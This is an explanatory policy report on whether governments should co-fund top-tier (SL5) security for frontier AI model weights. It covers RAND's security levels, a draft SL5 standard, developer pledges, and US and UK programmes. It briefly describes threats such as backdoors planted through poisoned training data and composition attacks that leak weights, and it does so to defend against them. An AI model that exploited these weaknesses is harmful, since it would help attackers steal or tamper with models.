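# Government co-investment in high-assurance security for frontier AI systems

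## What the highest security tiers require

Frontier AI systems are the most capable AI models at a given time. The companies that train them, called frontier developers, store each model as a very large file, and a foreign intelligence service with a copy could run the model itself. Government co-investment means that a state commits money, facilities, expertise or services alongside a company's own spending to reach a shared security goal. High-assurance security, the demanding end of the range, requires evidence strong enough to justify confidence that the protections will hold against a capable attacker, not just a list of measures.

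Whether governments should help pay for the highest security tier depends largely on what the money would buy. Some requirements are construction work that a rich company could commission now, some are unsolved research problems, and a few are hard to get from anyone except a state.

### What an attacker gains

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. RAND (2024), the American research organisation whose report on securing weights introduced the security scale used below, concentrated on them because they embody the computing power, data and improvements in method that make a model expensive. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief avoids those costs but still needs the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run the copy. RAND put the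 cost of running it at under half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). Nobody monitors a stolen copy, and the developer can no longer restrict its use. RAND judged in 2024 that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly.

RAND looked only at theft. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the top of the scale, also covers tampering and disruption. An attacker who can alter a model or its training data can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen input sets off, while the owner goes on trusting the model with research or security engineering. An attacker who destroys weights or corrupts the research around them gains no model but delays a competitor, which a state that is behind might value highly. These attacks also need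 different defences from theft, because slowing the traffic out of a building doesn't stop poisoned data from coming in.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scale to the techniques that make models better. It reports that between 2012 and 2023, such techniques halved the computing power a language model needed for a given performance about every eight months. A rival who steals a year's worth of them therefore gets the equivalent of roughly three times the hardware. Weights can sit on a few guarded servers, but techniques are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and someone can leak one in conversation.

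### Five levels, defined by attacker

RAND defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the strongest attacker a system should withstand at each level. AI 2027's *Security Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of future AI progress, restates the upper levels in numbers. The last column of the table uses those numbers for SL3 and SL4, and figures from the draft standard for SL5.

| Level | Attacker | Typical examples | Rough scale of one operation |
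|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks | – |
| SL2 | Professionals acting opportunistically | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs | – |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | About 10 experienced people |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | About 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
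| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The few targets a leading state wants most | About 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

An SL5-type operation has ten times the people and a hundred times the budget of an SL4-type operation. The attackers have expertise years ahead of anything public, and they use infrastructure and access that their state has built up over decades. RAND thinks the leading states can run SL4-type operations more than a hundred times a year, but they rarely run SL5-type operations.

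To build its scale of security levels, RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal model weights (from password theft to military takeover), and had the experts score how feasible each one was for each class of attacker. RAND then assigned each defence to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the attack it counters. The experts agreed fairly well about what criminals could do and much less about what states could do. They disagreed most over side-channel attacks, which read secrets from a machine's physical emissions, and over whether states hold large numbers of zero-days (software flaws unknown to the vendor). The evidence is therefore weakest for the levels a government would be funding. RAND guesses that the scores err towards underestimating attackers, since most state operations never become public and a state that has already built its tools can reuse them with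 little extra effort.

The wording is also cautious. RAND defines the first four levels by what a system "can likely thwart", while Thiergart and colleagues claim only that SL5 "could plausibly thwart" its attacker. RAND described its lists of measures as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, leaving others to develop those.

### The draft standard for SL5

Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort started in March 2025. About a hundred people take part in its technical work, including security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data-centre operators. The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US standards agency's catalogue of security controls, so it lists only what SL5 would add or change.

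Version 0.1 is also deliberately partial. It covers requirements with long lead times: buildings, hardware and organisational skills that a company cannot retrofit quickly. The aim is to have these in place by 2028 or 2029, so that a developer could reach SL5 within six months of choosing to. Most of the ordinary controls for a high-security system are left to later versions, so a developer that met every requirement in version 0.1 would not yet be at SL5.

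#### Network and weight enclaves

The SL5 network has no connection to any outside network. It contains weight enclaves, which are smaller isolated zones for every machine that touches protected weights, whether to train, run or fine-tune the model or to examine its internals. Each enclave occupies a single facility and has no direct network link to any other enclave. Enclaves run only tested, cryptographically signed code. Researchers cannot open an interactive coding session in an enclave, which is a real change for those who work by trial and error. They can still experiment in the wider SL5 network. AI-written experiments also run there, in confined machines with few privileges.

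The wider network may span several sites. Traffic between them passes through two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. The paper leaves open whether even this would hold against the most capable states.

A developer cannot serve the public from inside the air-gapped SL5 network, which costs it customer revenue. RAND assumed that frontier models normally have to be online, because customers reach them over the internet. Thiergart and colleagues instead design for a developer close to automating its own AI research, on the theory that such a model earns more by doing research inside the company than by answering customers. If that theory is wrong or premature, the developer has to choose between the highest security tier and the revenue from its best model.

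#### The cap on outbound bandwidth

The enclave's final safeguard is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave. RAND already lists hardware-enforced limits on output rate at SL4. Such a limit slows theft because the time needed to steal a file is its size (10¹² bytes per terabyte) divided by the output rate.

- At 1 megabyte a second (10⁶ bytes), it takes 10⁶ seconds to leave, or about 12 days.
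- At 10 kilobytes a second (10⁴ bytes), it takes 10⁸ seconds, or about 3 years.

The limit is attractive because it holds even if nobody notices the theft. Thiergart and colleagues give no figure for the threshold, which they list as an open question. Each organisation would calibrate it to the size of its model and the attacker it fears.

An attacker who by definition works for years can easily wait twelve days to extract the weights. Having to wait three years is a serious obstacle, and the stolen model would be three years old by the end, though a thief who could compress the weights to a quarter of their size would need under ten months. RAND also expected weights to grow well beyond the terabytes of 2024, and extracting five terabytes would take about 16 years.

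The limit also restricts legitimate traffic. If a token takes about four bytes, 10 kilobytes a second carries 2,500 tokens a second, so fifty copies of a model writing fifty tokens a second each would reach the limit. An automated research programme might well need thousands of copies. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, combining results inside the enclave, or sending out only high-level plans for weaker models to carry out. Their whole approach assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs a company needs, and they say that other controls would have to take over if that assumption fails.

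Larger transfers must travel on encrypted physical media, which makes training one model across several sites slow or perhaps impossible. One speculative remedy in the draft is to synchronise the sites once a day by carrying drives between buildings. The limit does not protect know-how, because a ten-kilobyte description of a training technique can leave in one second. To protect know-how, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely on compartmentalisation, so that few people and few machines ever hold all of it.

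#### Buildings to intelligence-agency rules

Every machine on the SL5 network, and every place from which staff access it, is in a "Red Zone". The rules for these zones come from ICD 705, the directive that governs how US intelligence agencies build rooms for their most sensitive material. Walls, floor and ceiling form one unbroken enclosure. The zones have no wireless devices, and no windows unless a safety code requires them. Each entrance has a pair of interlocking doors that admits one authorised person at a time. Shielding and power conditioning, which belong to a class of countermeasures code-named TEMPEST, stop signals from leaking out as radio emissions or along the electricity supply.

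In places the draft is stricter than the intelligence agencies' own practice. It requires hardened, alarmed conduit for cables that carry enclave traffic out of a Red Zone, even when the traffic is encrypted, whereas the ordinary rule covers only unencrypted traffic. It also requires racks that process protected weights to have their own additional shield, which cuts emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. The authors are not sure that racks need the full 100 decibels. They are also unsure how much of ICD 705 should apply, since a developer worried only about theft of weights needs less of it than one that also fears sabotage. The draft lets a company's own security chief accredit the site, a choice the authors question.

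Construction is the clearest example of a long lead time. Builders should put shielding in the walls before the servers arrive, because it is hard to add to a finished commercial data centre.

#### Accelerators that do not trust their host

AI models run on accelerators, specialised chips that sit inside a server and take instructions from its main processor, the host. In an ordinary machine, an attacker who controls the host can read the accelerator's memory, including the model's weights. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to protect itself. It would receive encrypted data, block the host's access to the relevant memory, decrypt the data, compute, encrypt the result, and only then restore the host's access. It would also encrypt its traffic to neighbouring chips, block unsigned code, resist physical tampering, and provide attestation, which is cryptographic evidence of its hardware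 and the software it is running.

Current hardware falls short of this. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips offer confidential computing, hardware protection for data during processing, but their memory isolation and code checks depend on a protected area in the host's processor. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to control both. Commercial chip makers also leave physical attacks out of their threat models, though an SL5 attacker might well try one. Anthropic's white paper on confidential inference likewise distinguishes between native support in the accelerator and a bridge from a protected area of the host's processor.

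A subtler gap is that a hostile host might run approved operations, each harmless by itself, in an order that leaks the weights a little at a time. The draft calls this a composition attack. One possible defense, from a 2024 research design named Ascend-CC, is to have the chip's firmware check the sequence of tasks. Another is to fuse many operations into larger blocks and verify each block as a whole, which developers could do without a chip maker's help but which would make their software more complicated. Nobody has yet shown that either defense works across training, fine-tuning and the rest of a developer's workload, and the draft lists this among its open questions.

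New chips take years to develop, and security features have to be included before tapeout, when the design goes to the factory. A developer that asks for them later has to wait for the next generation of chips.

#### Staff

The draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels, the lowest of which requires only a baseline check. At the highest level, custodians of the weights complete a long disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, sit for verified interviews, accept restrictions on later employment, and repeat the screening every 13 months. Only custodians may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and even they may not enter alone. Two people, at least one of them a custodian, must approve operations on the weights.

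These measures imitate government clearance without the government's legal powers or records. Thiergart and colleagues call them the strongest approximation the private sector can manage, but doubt they are enough against the attacker they describe. State privacy laws, such as those in California and Illinois, may limit how closely a company can watch its staff, and there is no settled way to screen foreign nationals to the same standard. A company that wants stronger vetting may need classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements or new legislation. It also needs time to set up a vetting department and clear the first custodians before the tier can go into operation.

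#### Supply chain

If someone alters a chip in the factory, every control built on it fails. The draft therefore calls for an inventory of suppliers, alternative sources where they exist, security terms that also bind subcontractors, inspection for tampering and counterfeits, and acceptance tests on a sample of accelerators to confirm that their security features work.

Thiergart and colleagues treat data as part of the supply chain too. They require all outside data to stay in a physically separate staging area until automated screening clears it, and people review whatever the screening flags. They admit that this is the weakest part of the scheme, because no existing method reliably detects malicious training data from a sophisticated attacker. They require the isolation anyway and ask developers to fund research into detection.

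Some of the better components are available only to the US government and its contractors. These include encryption devices that the National Security Agency certifies to a higher grade than the commercial one in the draft, and chips from the Trusted Foundry programme, a US government scheme for vetted manufacture.

### What developers now promise

Older accounts of developers' commitments can mislead because policies such as Anthropic's have changed a lot. In September 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safety and security measures that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy that way. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic had therefore committed to pause if it could not put the required measures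 in place before reaching the next capability level.

The company gave up that general commitment in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing protections, which it labels ASL-3. For models that can automate AI research, it also plans "moonshot" research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers, and central logs of all critical development work, which it would use AI to search for signs of insider threats. Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" appears only among the industry-wide recommendations, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. It cites a collective action problem, in which careless developers would set the pace of development if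 the careful ones stopped.

Anthropic still makes a narrower promise. If it has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a model able to automate AI research, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

Anthropic plans research towards the highest tier but has not committed to reaching it. It sets out such research plans in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it may change and whose goals it calls "not hard commitments". Its recommendation to developers is also slightly at odds with RAND's definitions. It asks them to show that theft of weights will not help users backed by "top-tier states" to cause a catastrophe, but then suggests SL4, which by definition stops a state's standard operations but not its top-priority ones.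 However, Anthropic adds that the requirement should rise or fall with the strongest plausible attacker outside a credible safety regime.

*The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that current best practice at frontier developers also falls short of SL5, and that on the default path, automated AI research will likely arrive before developers reach SL5. The SL5 Task Force exists to change that path, so it is not a neutral judge, but nothing in Anthropic's policy contradicts it.

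### Five forms of co-investment

A government could close the gap in several ways, which differ in who pays, who owns the result and which missing pieces they supply.

1. In a cost-shared grant, the state pays a set fraction of an approved expense. The company pays the rest and keeps what it builds. This suits anything with an invoice, such as shielded rooms or racks.
2. Joint research puts public and private teams on problems that have no product to buy: screening of poisoned data, composition attacks, training across enclaves. The SL5 Task Force intends to propose partnerships of this kind with agencies like DARPA, the US defence research agency. The output is mostly knowledge, which can serve every developer unless somebody classifies it.
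3. Services in kind need not involve any payment to the company. The state shares threat intelligence, vets staff against its own records, or sends a red team, a group with authority to attack the system in order to test it. For vetting this may be the only form that works, because no grant lets a company buy access to government files. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise expect that some measures at the top two levels may be out of reach without government help.
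4. In a government-owned facility, the state builds the site and keeps it, and the developer moves its models in as a tenant or contractor. The state then controls the walls, the guards and the terms of entry. It also bears the loss if the design goes out of date or nobody comes.
5. The state can also make a purchase or a permit conditional on security. It might buy AI services only from companies at a given level, or grant quicker permission for a data centre and its power supply. A large public order for accelerators with the missing features would put similar pressure on a chip maker. A permit may cost the treasury very little, since the company pays for the security and recovers the money through the contract or the earlier start. It counts as co-investment only while the company can sensibly decline. A permit that no developer can do without is regulation.

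## What governments have promised and funded so far

The American and British governments have both promised to help secure frontier AI, but their documents on this contain very few figures. So far, the two governments have produced instructions to officials, bills still pending in Congress, and questions to industry.

How firmly a government has committed itself depends on the type of document. The US Congress funds programmes in two steps. An authorisation act permits a programme and may cap its budget, but the agency has no money for it until Congress passes an appropriations act. A president can order agencies to act, but they must use money Congress has already given them. A request for information is a weaker commitment still, since it obliges a government to do little more than consider the replies.

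### NSPM-11, section 4(b): computing facilities

The main American document is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June. Most of it is about getting commercial AI to soldiers and intelligence officers faster, but two clauses are relevant to who pays for security.

Section 4(b) gave the president's science adviser and budget director 90 days, until about 3 September, to write a roadmap for giving every national security agency enough advanced computing. The roadmap should include "advanced AI computing facilities with the appropriate high security requirements", and a test range where agencies can try AI on national security tasks.

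This resembles the government-owned facility described above, except that the government is also the tenant. The clause does not provide for a company to train or store its own models there. It also does not define "appropriate". A building that met the ordinary intelligence-agency rules would probably qualify, but the SL5 draft has further requirements.

Developers might still benefit indirectly if the government's orders bring shielded racks or better accelerators onto the market. That depends on the specification and on whether someone pays for the construction.

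The clause does not guarantee any such payment, because Section 7(b) makes the whole memorandum depend on available appropriations. The clause itself contains the words "subject to the availability of appropriations," but they come right after the test range and could be read as covering only the range. Officials can write a roadmap on their existing salaries, but building anything takes a new appropriation or money moved from something else.

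### NSPM-11, section 4(c): partnerships

Section 4(c) is much closer to co-investment. It gave the Secretary of War (the defence secretary's current title), the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) 120 days, until about 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the country's most advanced AI. The NSA is to act through its AI Security Center, which works with industry on protecting AI. The partnerships may include:

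- sharing threat intelligence;
- joint red-team exercises;
- help with vetting staff;
- joint security research "that the private sector cannot undertake alone";
- better physical and cyber security at data centres;
- technical support like that which the government gives to defence suppliers.

A developer cannot buy some of these, especially vetting against government records. The same could be true of a joint red team, if the government's testers know how foreign intelligence services operate.

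The phrase about research reads like a rule for what deserves public money, but it is ambiguous. A company might be unable to do the research alone because it costs too much, because the necessary knowledge is classified, or because rivals would get most of the benefit. Screening training data for poisoning fits the last case, since every developer needs it and whoever paid for it would help all the others. A shielded room fits none of these cases if the company can afford one. NSPM-11 leaves the agencies to decide what qualifies.

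The clause places light obligations on both sides. "May include" means that the agencies can pick from the list, and threat briefings for a handful of companies would arguably satisfy it. A company can decline, and one that accepts takes on no security duty under section 4(c). (A separate clause, on ending contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, gives the government more leverage.)

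Section 4(c) names only one attack, distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Developers may well want help with this, but distillation works through the service they sell to customers, and a model inside an air-gapped SL5 network isn't connected to such a service. A partnership could therefore work on distillation for its whole first year without bringing any developer closer to SL5, the highest tier.

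Under the memorandum, four officials share the lead, and their agencies need to coordinate their dealings with companies only "when practicable". The memorandum is not addressed to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian body that also works with AI developers.

It is unclear whether the agencies met either deadline. Sections 4(b) and 4(c) do not require them to publish anything, whereas the clauses on baseline security practices and test methods anticipate publication. A roadmap for classified computing could well be classified itself, and a partnership on vetting or threat intelligence could run for months before anyone announced it, so a lack of public information would be weak evidence that the agencies had done nothing.

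### One act in force and two bills

Section 6601 of the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) concerns NSA guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage. Guidance costs the government little and could be useful, because the NSA knows far more than any company about how states attack. Its usefulness depends on how much of that knowledge the NSA will put in a document that engineers without security clearances can read. Companies still pay for any protections they build in response.

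The *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (S. 4615, 2026) would go further. The Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) announced in May that it had passed the bill 14 to 3.

Under section 701, the AI Security Center would run a three-year pilot programme to share intelligence with AI companies. This could include signs that an attacker has entered a company's network or tampered with its training data, attempts to extract a model's abilities, and plans for sabotage. These match the threats in the draft SL5 standard fairly well. The Center would have to write procedures for making secret reports usable, for example with "tear lines" that separate the releasable part of a report from the rest. It could brief companies one at a time or in groups.

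Eligibility is narrow. A participant must supply AI services or infrastructure to an intelligence agency or the Defense Department, so a frontier developer without such a contract would be excluded even if a foreign intelligence service badly wanted its weights. The definition also requires a participant to be a US citizen, which is an odd condition for a corporation, since the rest of the section is clearly written for companies. The NSA may select for mature cybersecurity and for staff who hold clearances or could get them. These criteria are sensible for a program that shares secrets, but they favour companies whose security is already good.

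Participants could use the intelligence only to counter malicious foreign activity. They could not pass it to outsiders and would have to follow rules on handling, storage and audit. Section 701 does not oblige them to report their own breaches or improve their defences. Anything they share with the government would be exempt from public disclosure and keep its trade-secret protection. The section also prevents the pilot from setting standards, and taking part would not count as certification.

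The pilot would also be slow to produce results. The Center would have 180 days from enactment to set it up. If the bill became law at the end of 2026, the pilot could start as late as June 2027 and run until June 2030. The Center's report on whether the pilot had worked would be due by about the end of March 2030, but the SL5 Task Force wants the long-lead preparations in place by 2028 or 2029.

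Under Section 704, the AI Security Center would offer a research test-bed to private and academic researchers "on a subsidized basis", while other federal agencies would pay its costs. Researchers could test a company's proprietary model before release if the company agreed. The NSA could restrict what they published only to protect classified or proprietary information, and it would then send the company nonbinding guidance.

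That subsidy goes to researchers, so a developer would benefit only from the researchers' findings. It is also uncertain whether the test-bed would help with the hardest open problems of SL5. To study composition attacks, for example, researchers need access to accelerators and their firmware as well as a model. The bill does not specify the hardware, and it requires the NSA to rely as far as practicable on resources provided under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

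Another provision, section 710, would require the NSA to review whether the federal process for deciding which software flaws to disclose to vendors works for flaws in AI systems, including those that allow model theft. Only a government is likely to know of many undisclosed flaws, and a developer facing attackers who stockpile them might value an early warning more than a grant. However, section 710 does not promise disclosure, and it calls for a new process only if the review finds the existing one inadequate.

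The House Intelligence Committee (2026) passed its own bill on 20 July, voting behind closed doors (Federal News Network, *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill*, 2026). According to its summary, the bill would codify and expand the role of the AI Security Center and strengthen requirements to share information on AI threats and safety. It would also significantly increase funding, but for intelligence agencies to access and use frontier models rather than to protect the models.

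Committee approval is the last known step for both bills. The intelligence authorisation acts for fiscal 2025 and 2026 each became law as a division of the annual defence authorisation act, so the fiscal 2027 defence act is the obvious way to enact their provisions. The House passed its version of the defence act in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Negotiators were still working on a joint House and Senate text in November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. The negotiators could adopt the intelligence provisions, rewrite them or drop them.

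### Where the money might come from

The only large sum that Congress has certainly appropriated is for the National Intelligence Program, which funds work across the intelligence agencies. The program received $78.1 billion for fiscal 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*, but the disclosure gives no separate figure for AI security. S. 4615 puts its amounts for intelligence activities in a classified schedule, and the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* explains that secrecy rules out publishing the details. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the AI Security Center already has money for helping companies, or whether the amount is growing.

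MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the administration asked for a much larger sum, $46 billion, for government-owned AI infrastructure, but this is only a request. It is part of a $350 billion package meant to pass by reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Some of the $46 billion could conceivably pay for the facilities in section 4(b), but MeriTalk does not connect it with securing frontier models, so counting it as co-investment in security would be a mistake.

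The request also met resistance in Congress, where House appropriators called the reconciliation strategy "risky and uncoordinated". The Senate's defence spending bill moves nearly $69 billion of the requested money into ordinary appropriations, including money for missile defence and munitions, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*. It is unclear whether any of the AI infrastructure money is included. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), dated 17 November, describes both the ordinary defence budget and the reconciliation package as unresolved, with Democrats about to take control of both chambers. Once they do, the president's party can no longer pass such a package without Democratic votes.

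Federal funding was due to run out after 11 December, and in early December negotiators were discussing a stopgap into late March, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026). Under a stopgap, agencies normally continue the previous year's work and cannot start new programmes. Unless Congress makes an exception, any partnerships under section 4(c) would have to rely on existing budgets until spring.

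The energy-permitting bill that the House passed on 1 December helps data-centre builders and costs the treasury little. It sets a general two-year limit on environmental impact statements and shortens the time for many lawsuits to 150 days. Its supporters expect faster construction of data centres and power plants. The Ritz Herald mentions no security condition in the bill. If there is none, developers get faster permits regardless of their security, and the government has less to bargain with later.

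### The British research programme

The UK government began with the unsolved technical problems. Three public bodies run a joint programme on secure AI infrastructure: the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the AI Security Institute, which studies and tests advanced models, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on cyber defence. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026), a call for information issued on 29 January, names eight initial research areas:

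1. Cross-domain solutions, which control what passes between networks of different trust levels, adapted to the speed and volume of AI work.
2. Trusted computing, including secure start-up and attestation that covers hardware, firmware, software, weights and AI agents.
3. Digital rights management for models, to make weights hard to copy and to verify that a machine is running the approved ones.
4. Confidential computing that outsiders can verify and that resists side-channel attacks better.
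5. Advanced cryptography that reduces how much of a model or its data is ever exposed.
6. Monitoring of the fast links between accelerators, servers and storage, to catch an intruder moving around or taking data out.
7. Records of activity across the whole AI system, for spotting anomalies and investigating breaches.
8. Defences against attackers who learn about a model or its data from its answers.

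The list overlaps heavily with the hardware and network gaps in the SL5 draft. The second, third and fourth areas address much the same weakness the draft identifies in current accelerators, and cross-domain work could help with moving results out of a weight enclave. The list has no separate area for staff vetting, shielded buildings or screening training data for poisoning. The last omission is the most surprising, because the call lists attempts to modify a system's behaviour as a threat. The government warned that the areas might change in response to feedback.

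Officials also asked what evidence or testing would build confidence in a solution, and which protections could be added to an existing data centre and which had to be built in from the start. They asked who the likely customers were and what level of investment the threat justified. If developers would pay for these products, government co-investment might only need to cover early research and testing. Without that demand, even successful pilots could produce good designs that are never installed.

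The call closed on 28 February. It offered no funding and was not a procurement or a competition. Submissions had to be unclassified and high-level, with a main text of at most five pages, so a developer could reveal little about its own weaknesses. The government planned to use the replies to refine its research priorities and to shape "near-term technical pilot activity", comparing approaches in a controlled environment. It also said it might publish a short summary of themes. The call gives no budget for the programme and no start date for the pilots, and it is unclear how far the programme or the pilots have advanced since.

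### The programmes compared

The table covers what is known about American and British measures as of early December 2026. Other governments may have their own schemes.

| Programme | Form of contribution | Public sum | Status | Company obligations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSPM-11, section 4(b) | High-security computing facilities and a test range for national security agencies | None stated; depends on appropriations | Instruction to agencies; roadmap due about 3 September 2026, delivery unclear | None |
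| NSPM-11, section 4(c) | Services in kind and joint research | None stated; depends on appropriations | Instruction to agencies; partnerships due about 3 October 2026, delivery unclear | None stated; participation is voluntary |
| Defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, section 6601 | NSA security guidance | – | Law since December 2025 | Guidance does not normally bind companies |
| S. 4615, section 701 | Threat intelligence, in a three-year pilot | None in the section; intelligence budget classified | Bill; passed by Senate committee | Restrictions on use, handling and disclosure |
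| S. 4615, section 704 | Subsidised research test-bed | None in the section; intelligence budget classified | Bill; passed by Senate committee | None; a company chooses whether to provide a model |
| House intelligence bill for fiscal 2027 | Larger role for the AI Security Center; more information sharing | – | Bill; passed by House committee | – |
| Request for government-owned AI infrastructure | Government-owned computing, with no reported link to securing companies' models | $46 billion requested | Reconciliation package unresolved in mid-November | – |
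| UK secure AI infrastructure programme | Joint research and technical pilots | None stated in the call | Call for information closed 28 February 2026; progress of pilots unclear | None; replies were voluntary |

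## The case for joint public and private funding

The programmes so far offer developers very little money for shielded rooms, guarded racks or new chips. Advocates of joint funding want governments to do more, and they give four reasons:

- companies suffer only part of the harm from a theft;
- a company that secures itself alone falls behind its rivals;
- only the state has some of the necessary inputs;
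- preparation has to start years before anyone knows whether the country will need the highest tier.

Some of these reasons support a grant, but others are better reasons for free services from government agencies or for a rule that binds every developer equally.

### Companies bear only part of the harm

When a theft hurts people other than the company that failed to prevent it, economists call that harm an externality. Sella Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* gives the example of a foreign state that plants backdoors in a model for use in a future war. The company's profits don't suffer until the war comes. Miles Brundage's *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* describes a theft that the public never hears about. Users and national security may suffer, but the company loses neither money nor reputation.

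One reasonable objection to public funding, discussed in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), is that developers already want to protect their intellectual property and reputation, and many have plenty of money and skilled engineers. Mitch and colleagues doubt that this is enough against the most capable states. They also concede that AI, unlike nuclear power or electricity, has little record of lapses at private companies causing serious public harm. Any estimate of the externality therefore depends on a judgement about future models.

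Suppose, using invented figures, that a security programme costs $1 billion and cuts the chance of theft from 20% to 5%. A theft would cost the company $2 billion and society as a whole $20 billion, including the company's loss.

- The company avoids an expected loss of 0.15 × $2 billion, or $0.3 billion. It would have to spend $1 billion to get that, so it declines.
- Society avoids an expected loss of 0.15 × $20 billion, or $3 billion, which is three times the cost.
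- A public contribution of $0.7 billion brings the company to break-even, and anything above that makes the programme worth its while. Everyone outside the company gains $2.7 billion, so the public still comes out about $2 billion ahead.

Even a developer with $100 billion in the bank would decline to fund the programme, because it returns only 30 cents for every dollar spent.

A 15-percentage-point cut in the chance of theft is worth $1 billion only to someone who would lose at least $6.7 billion from a theft ($1 billion ÷ 0.15). The case for a subsidy holds only if the company would lose less than that and society would lose more. The table changes one assumption at a time.

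| Change to the example | Company's gain | Society's gain | Contribution needed | Worth $1 billion to society? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.3 billion | $3 billion | $0.7 billion | Yes |
| A theft would cost the company $7 billion | $1.05 billion | $3 billion | None | Yes, but the company would pay unaided |
| Security cuts the chance of theft only to 16% | $0.08 billion | $0.8 billion | $0.92 billion | No |
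| A theft would cost society $5 billion | $0.3 billion | $0.75 billion | $0.7 billion | No |
| Three-quarters of the prevented thefts move to a rival with an equally good model | $0.3 billion | $0.75 billion | $0.7 billion | No |

The fall in the chance of theft is probably the shakiest of these assumptions, since nobody has measured it for SL5.

The problem in the last row is also serious for any programme that helps a single company. Brundage estimated, when OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was new, that no developer was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. If that is still roughly true, a state that can't break into the best-guarded developer can steal a model nearly as good from a competitor. A subsidy would then have to cover all the leading developers to be worth much.

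The externality argument supports providing cash up to the company's shortfall. It doesn't show that taxpayers must provide it, since a rule or legal liability could also change the company's choice.

### A company that moves alone falls behind

Brundage thinks the direct costs of security (staff, hardware, software) matter less to an AI company than the delays it causes. Fewer employees can do work that requires the model weights if access is restricted, and fewer people look at each research problem if the company compartmentalizes its knowledge. He argues that no company could accept a measure that slowed it by half or drove its researchers to a competitor. Most measures would do far less harm than that, but adopting all of them at once would set a company back heavily.

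The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, calls the result a market failure. Developers are racing each other, and any developer that spends enough to keep out the best Chinese state hackers risks losing the race. Anthropic gives much the same reason for not committing to SL4 unilaterally.

Government cash is a poor remedy for sales lost to rivals. Suppose the programme in the example also delays the company's products, and the company loses $2 billion in sales to them. Its shortfall rises from $0.7 billion to $2.7 billion, nearly three times the cost of the security. A government that covered this shortfall would mostly be paying for lost sales. If rivals had to adopt the same measures at the same time, most of the $2 billion loss would disappear, and $0.7 billion would be enough again.

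So the competition argument mainly supports coordination, such as a common standard with a single start date. That works among companies under one government. Mitch and colleagues warn that strict requirements could give an advantage to foreign competitors, such as those in China, who may not face similar rules. Strict requirements could also shut out smaller domestic companies that can't afford to comply.

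Even when developers coordinate on security, it still slows them all down. Cheaper and more convenient security would reduce the slowdown, and public money has a clearer role here. Brundage gives the example of single sign-on, which lets staff use one login for many services and is both safer and easier than what it replaced. A company that pays to develop a tool like this captures only part of the benefit, so it invests too little.

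He names two priorities for investment. The first is confidential computing that works for full-sized models and has withstood serious attacks. Governments could fund research, give chip makers tax credits, and promise to consider such features in future contracts. The second is openly published designs for letting staff query and fine-tune a model without being able to copy it. The designs would include worked examples for several kinds of chip and model, which each company could adapt.

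In both cases the money goes to researchers, software maintainers or chip makers, and every developer can use the result. This is a good reason to fund shared research, but it doesn't justify buying one developer a shielded building.

### Some inputs exist only in government

The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* argues that AI companies cannot secure their most advanced internal models alone. That claim is too strong for buildings and server hardware, but much more plausible for classified intelligence, staff vetting, certain kinds of attack testing, and technology the state has not shared.

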